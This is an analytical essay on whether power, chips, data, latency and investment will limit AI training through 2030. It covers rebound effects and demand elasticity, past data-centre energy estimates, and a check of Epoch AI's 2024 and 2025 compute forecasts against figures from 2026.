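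*Expert Assessment* (2025) goes further on similar evidence, calling rebound one of the best-supported mechanisms by which AI harms the environment. It claims that companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains in growth. It also includes indirect rebound, in which people spend the time or money that AI saves them on something else that uses resources. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of the research, found that 31 per cent of the studies of AI's wider effects discuss rebound. The review is more cautious, stating only that efficiency gains may trigger rebounds that cancel the benefits.

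An AI company could produce much better evidence by cutting the price of one unchanged model for a random half of its business customers and comparing how much each half used over the following months. This would separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of better models. It would probably underestimate the price elasticity of demand, because it would miss products that only become worth building when prices have stayed low for years.

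### When efficiency kept up with demand

An earlier alarm about computing's electricity use proved false. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in the *Forbes* article *Dig More Coal—the PCs Are Coming* that the internet already used about 8 per cent of American electricity. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of the grid's output within a decade.

Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the internet estimate about eight times too high. Huber and Mills had assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, when a computer and monitor drew well under 200. Berkeley researchers later put all office and network equipment at about 2 per cent of national electricity use. Even in 2023, data centres used only 4.4 per cent. Huber and Mills were wrong mostly because they started from bad measurements,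 and the growth they projected multiplied the error.

Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, provide a stronger counter-example, because in this case demand for computing did rise sharply. They estimated that computing in the world's data centres grew by 550 per cent between 2010 and 2018, while electricity use grew by only 6 per cent. Energy use per unit of computing fell by about 20 per cent a year. Servers had improved, operators ran several customers' programs on machines that used to stand idle, and companies moved their work from small server rooms to large centres that needed less cooling. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) similarly reports that data-centre workloads grew by 340 per cent and energy use by 20 to 70 per cent.

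These numbers say something about the elasticity too. Computing grew 6.5-fold and energy 1.06-fold, so efficiency improved by a factor of about 6.1. If efficiency had caused all the growth in computing, η would have been 1.03, almost exactly the value at which savings and extra use cancel out. But people were also buying smartphones and switching to streamed video. If those changes alone would have doubled demand for computing, the elasticity was about 0.65, and efficiency reduced energy use substantially. (This treats energy savings as if they lowered the whole price of computing, which they don't, so the true relationship is looser.)

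Energy use did not stay flat. Researchers at the Berkeley laboratory estimate that American data centres used three times as much electricity in 2023 as in 2014. Some of the earlier savings also cannot be repeated. If cooling and power conversion add 20 per cent to the electricity the servers use, as Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4, eliminating that overhead would save only a sixth of the total. Reducing idle server time would also save less than before, because companies try to keep expensive AI chips busy.

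Efficiency gains within AI are still very large. *The environmental impact of ICT* quotes Google as saying it cut the energy for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps 33-fold in one year. Total energy for such prompts would have risen only if people had sent more than 33 times as many. But a growing number of unusually demanding requests can raise total energy enormously while hardly changing the median, for example if one user in twenty sets an agent to work for an hour.

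Amory Lovins, an energy analyst who has promoted efficiency since the 1970s, argued in 2025 that forecasts of AI's power needs were too high. His argument deserves consideration because in 1976 he sketched a much lower path for American energy use than officials expected, and actual use stayed closer to his. Developers also tend to request several grid connections for each data centre they intend to build, which supports his view. But even if demand is far below the forecasts, there can still be a shortage if suppliers cannot build enough capacity in time. The largest AI sites have kept growing quickly since he wrote.

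### A fixed task and a growing industry

Efficiency gains postpone any limit on a fixed task. At Amodei's rate, a laboratory reproducing last year's best model would need a quarter of the original computation. Countries with few chips benefit in the same way, which is why DeepSeek could come close to the frontier with a fairly small cluster.

The AI industry takes on new tasks each year, so the elasticity of demand determines whether efficiency gains delay the supply limit or bring it nearer. In a hypothetical case, demand for AI work doubles each year for reasons other than efficiency, efficiency improves fourfold a year, and the supply of chips is fixed at ten times present use.

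| Case | Yearly growth in chips needed | Years until demand reaches supply |
|---|---|---|
| No efficiency gains | 2.0x | 3.3 |
| Gains with elasticity 0.7 | 1.3x | 8.3 |
| Gains with elasticity 1.3 | 3.0x | 2.1 |

The same improvement delays the shortage by five years in one case and brings it forward by more than a year in the other. In the second case, though, the world also gets far more AI work out of the chips before they run short.

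For training, the elasticity is probably at least 1. A developer that keeps its budget fixed and puts every saving into a better model has an elasticity of exactly 1, so its need for chips doesn't change. Amodei wrote that companies typically spend more when efficiency improves, because a more capable model is worth more to them. The steep rise in Anthropic's computing bill since 2023 is consistent with that, although most of the increase may have had other causes.

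The price elasticity of demand for everyday use is harder to guess and could fall over time. Someone who already has every email drafted for almost nothing won't want ten times as many drafts when the price drops again. Demand for agents that write software or run experiments has no such obvious ceiling, and these agents also use the most memory and computing power per request.

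## Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of four limits to 2030, checked against 2026

The forecasts above mostly concern one input at a time, but a training run needs text, chips and electricity together. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a run power, chips, data and latency would each allow by 2030. Latency is the minimum time each training step takes, however many chips a developer uses. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then.

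That is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, which had taken about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text. The existing trend led to the same level. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growing fourfold a year for six more years would multiply that by about 4,000.

| Limit | Range in 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
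| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | at least 290 to 440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The researchers gave each range an 80 per cent chance of containing the true value. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.

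### Power and chips

For power, Epoch AI started from Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Its 16,000 processors needed about 27 MW, or 1,700 watts each once networking and cooling are included. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 5,000 times larger. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, and they expected developers to double efficiency again by calculating with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. They also expected runs to last three times as long, which spreads the work out:

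27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

The range for a single site came mostly from companies' plans. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant, and OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly discussing a 5 GW campus. For a run spread across several sites, the researchers started with total American data-centre capacity, which they projected would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other computing would need about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. They guessed that the best-supplied company would have a third of that and could devote 80 per cent of its share to one run, or about 8 GW. They thought the network links between sites would limit the run less than power would.

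They applied the same shares to chips. Production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year, held back by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which did turn out to be the bottlenecks in 2025. Their median forecast was that one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs only about 16 million for six months:

16 × 10⁶ chips × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

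The 0.4 allows for chips running well below their peak speed in training.

### Data and the cost of writing more

Text alone would not have supported the forecast. The indexed web held about 30 times as much text as the largest datasets of 2024. Compute-optimal training on all of it would need a model 30 times larger and therefore 900 times the compute, about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The forecast therefore relied on images and video, which Epoch AI converted into tokens at a rate it called extremely rough.

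The top of the data range depends on some generous assumptions. The researchers' example starts with 6,000 trillion tokens of text, images and video and doubles that by 2030. A filter then removes 80 per cent, and the model reads the rest ten times, which gives about 20,000 trillion tokens. Tong and colleagues later found that video taught a model almost nothing about language, so a language model may get little use from much of this supply.

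The researchers left synthetic data out of the range but estimated its cost. Suppose a developer's best model has N parameters, and the developer wants to train another with ten times the compute. The new model would have √10 times as many parameters, so training it on one token would take 6 × √10 × N operations. If the old model did ten times its normal work to write each token well, that would take 10 × 2N operations. The ratio is

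20N / (6√10 N) ≈ 1.05

Generating the data would therefore take about as much computation as training on it, doubling the total. With computation growing fourfold a year, that would delay the trend by six months. The estimate assumes that ten times the work makes the text good enough to train a much stronger model, an assumption the researchers called very speculative.

### The latency limit

A developer can shorten a training run by adding chips, but only up to a point. Training updates the model's parameters after each batch of tokens, and the next batch can't start until that update is finished. Within a batch, each layer needs the output of the layer before it. Chips can share the arithmetic in a layer, but starting each calculation and exchanging the results takes some time, no matter how many chips there are.

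If t is the minimum time per layer, L the number of layers, D the number of tokens and B the number of tokens in a batch, the whole run takes at least

T = t × L × D/B

Training with larger batches takes fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens barely improve each parameter update, so training takes nearly as many steps as before. Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the size GPT-4's developers were rumoured to have used.

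Each layer needs four large multiplications on the way forward through the model and four on the way back. Inside a single server, each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds: 4.5 to start it and 9.2 to exchange results. In a cluster of 300 million H100s, results would have to travel between servers, which would raise the minimum to about 50 microseconds per multiplication, or about 400 microseconds per layer.

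A model with 240 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would process 4,800 trillion tokens in 80 million batches. It would have about 670 layers under the researchers' rule relating depth to model size, so each batch would take at least 0.27 seconds. The run would last about 250 days and use 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A much larger model would need more layers and more batches, and could not finish within the nine months the researchers allowed, even with unlimited chips.

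The same calculation puts the minimum time for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at less than a month, so latency shouldn't be an obstacle this decade. But if compute kept growing fourfold a year after that, runs would reach 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP in under three years. Developers would then need faster connections, larger batches or models with fewer layers.

### Taking the lowest limit

A training run has to fit within all four limits, so the lowest one caps its size. When the limits are uncertain, the combined estimate is lower than the separate ones suggest, because any of the four may turn out lower than expected. If four independent limits each had a 50% chance of allowing a given run, the chance that all four would allow it would be one in sixteen.

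Epoch AI drew random values for every input, calculated the four limits and kept the lowest, then repeated the process many times. Some inputs were correlated in these draws. For example, heavy investment would probably raise both chip production and power supply.

The published ranges allow a rough check of the result. Treating each range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives a 50 per cent chance that power would allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, compared with about 80 per cent for chips, about 82 per cent for data and nearly 100 per cent for latency. The chance that all four would allow it is about 33 per cent if the limits are independent and 50 per cent if they are perfectly correlated. A run with an even chance of being feasible would therefore use between 1 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

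The researchers' own ranges therefore do not justify calling this scale "very likely possible". In their defence, they assumed that nobody would build more power stations than utilities and analysts already expected. They calculated that even if developers paid for all the new plants, power would add only about 40 per cent to the cost of the chips in 2030.

The researchers also didn't predict that anyone would carry out such a run. The chips for a three-month run would cost around $200 billion, and the researchers left open whether investors would pay. The forecast could still be right even if nobody has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. It would clearly fail only if a developer with the money tried and couldn't get enough chips, power or data.

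### What changed in the 2025 revision

In September 2025 Epoch AI revisited the question in *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. The researchers again expected growth to continue, but now to about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the compute of the earlier forecast. They put the power demand at about 10 GW, up from 6 GW.

The length of training runs could explain most of the difference. In 2024 the researchers expected runs to become three times as long. In 2025 they cited reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. Without that increase in length, the 2024 calculation gives 17 GW for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and about 8 GW for 10²⁹. The researchers instead got their 10 GW by extending a trend in which the power used by frontier runs grew 2.1-fold a year.

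A 10 GW training run would need at least two sites of the largest size considered likely in the 2024 study. The researchers conceded that runs beyond a few gigawatts might be impossible to organise by 2030, but they expected developers to spread them across several data centres. They were less worried about data than before, citing an estimate that DeepSeek had turned tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems into trillions of tokens of generated text for training R1. They now considered investment the largest uncertainty.

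### Training runs up to late 2026

The end of 2026 is about 2.4 years after the first forecast, so on a fourfold yearly trend the largest run should by then have reached

5 × 10²⁵ × 4^2.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

xAI was ahead of this trend in July 2025, when it released Grok 4. It had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times the trend value for that month. A year later, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If nobody has passed it by the end of 2026, the record will be a little over a third of the trend value.

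But nobody outside the companies can tell whether that has happened, because there seems to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. At least one existing site could have handled a training run large enough to stay on the trend. Such a run would need about 330,000 H100-equivalents for two months, and the New Carlisle campus that Anthropic uses has about 700,000. If the largest runs did fall behind the trend, a shortage of chips or power at the biggest sites is an unlikely reason.

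Developers may instead have chosen to use their chips differently. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Developers were then expanding reinforcement learning, which had used little compute at first and so could grow very quickly for a while. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others said in early 2025 that they could sustain that rate for at most one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. If they were right, reinforcement learning can no longer grow much faster than their total computing power. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 for safety reasons, so those pauses are not evidence of an input limit.

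### More chips, but a smaller share for each run

The 2024 forecast for chips has held up well. Epoch AI estimated that the world had between 1.5 and 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2024. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). New capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, within the 1.9- to 2.9-fold range that the 2024 assumptions about production and chip speed imply. In October 2026 Epoch AI saw some signs that growth was slowing, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

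The assumptions about who would use the chips have held up less well. In 2024 the researchers assumed the leading developer would have about a third of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 per cent of those in operation. Google owned about a quarter of the total, but roughly half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, and it also needed chips for recommendation systems. The five largest laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's capacity.

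These estimates are rough. OpenAI disclosed its data centres' power capacity, which outsiders can use to estimate the number of chips, but the figure for Anthropic is based partly on an internal OpenAI memo. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory as especially uncertain.

Developers also use much less of their capacity for a single run than the 80 per cent assumed in 2024. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI found that serving users took 60 to 80 per cent of the compute at large developers. Much of the rest goes on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which draws on the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed AI capacity while it lasted, compared with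 the 26 per cent the 2024 study assumed for 2030.

The next table shows when the world would have enough chips for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, depending on what share of the world's chips one developer uses for the run. It starts from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and assumes the total grows 2.5-fold a year.

| Share of world capacity in one run | Six-month run | Two-month run |
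|---|---|---|
| 20% | mid-2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 10% | spring 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 2.5% | autumn 2029 | end of 2030 |

Even at the 2025 share, there would be enough chips by the end of 2030 if growth continued and developers could power them.

The 2024 estimate for power may prove too cautious. It implied that the best-supplied company would have about 10 GW in 2030. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching 1.9 GW, and that the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. That would be about three years ahead of the 2024 estimate, although data centres often get grid connections late.

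Epoch AI argued in *AI in 2030* against the view that the cost of serving users will crowd out training, because a better-trained model needs less computation to give an answer of the same quality. Evidence at the time suggested that using ten times as much computation for training could cut the computation needed for answers by about a factor of ten. A developer that uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for answers could then get the same results with 10 for each. This is a good reason to expect training as a whole to keep a substantial share of computation, but most of that share could still go to experiments and reinforcement learning for several smaller models.

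### Whether investors will keep paying

The leading laboratories have kept increasing their share of the world's chips. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI considered a scenario in which Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the industry.

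Continued fourfold annual growth would then become extraordinarily expensive. Chips deliver about 30 per cent more computing power per dollar each year, so spending would have to rise about threefold a year. Spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. If it were still $1 trillion in 2027, threefold growth would bring it to $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up growth across the whole economy.

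The case for spending that much depends on what AI might earn. According to the 2024 study, the world's workers are paid about $60 trillion a year, so automating even a modest part of their work could justify trillions in investment. Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, much faster than the threefold yearly growth that *AI in 2030* used for AI companies. But the largest cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on construction, so they would need outside money or much higher profits to keep up the pace.

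Reluctant investors would slow scaling but might not stop it. If chip sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, spending then stayed flat, and chips kept improving by 30 per cent a year, companies would still have bought about 225 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2029. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 7 per cent of them for six months. A developer with that many chips would have to decide whether training one larger model was worth more than using them to serve customers.
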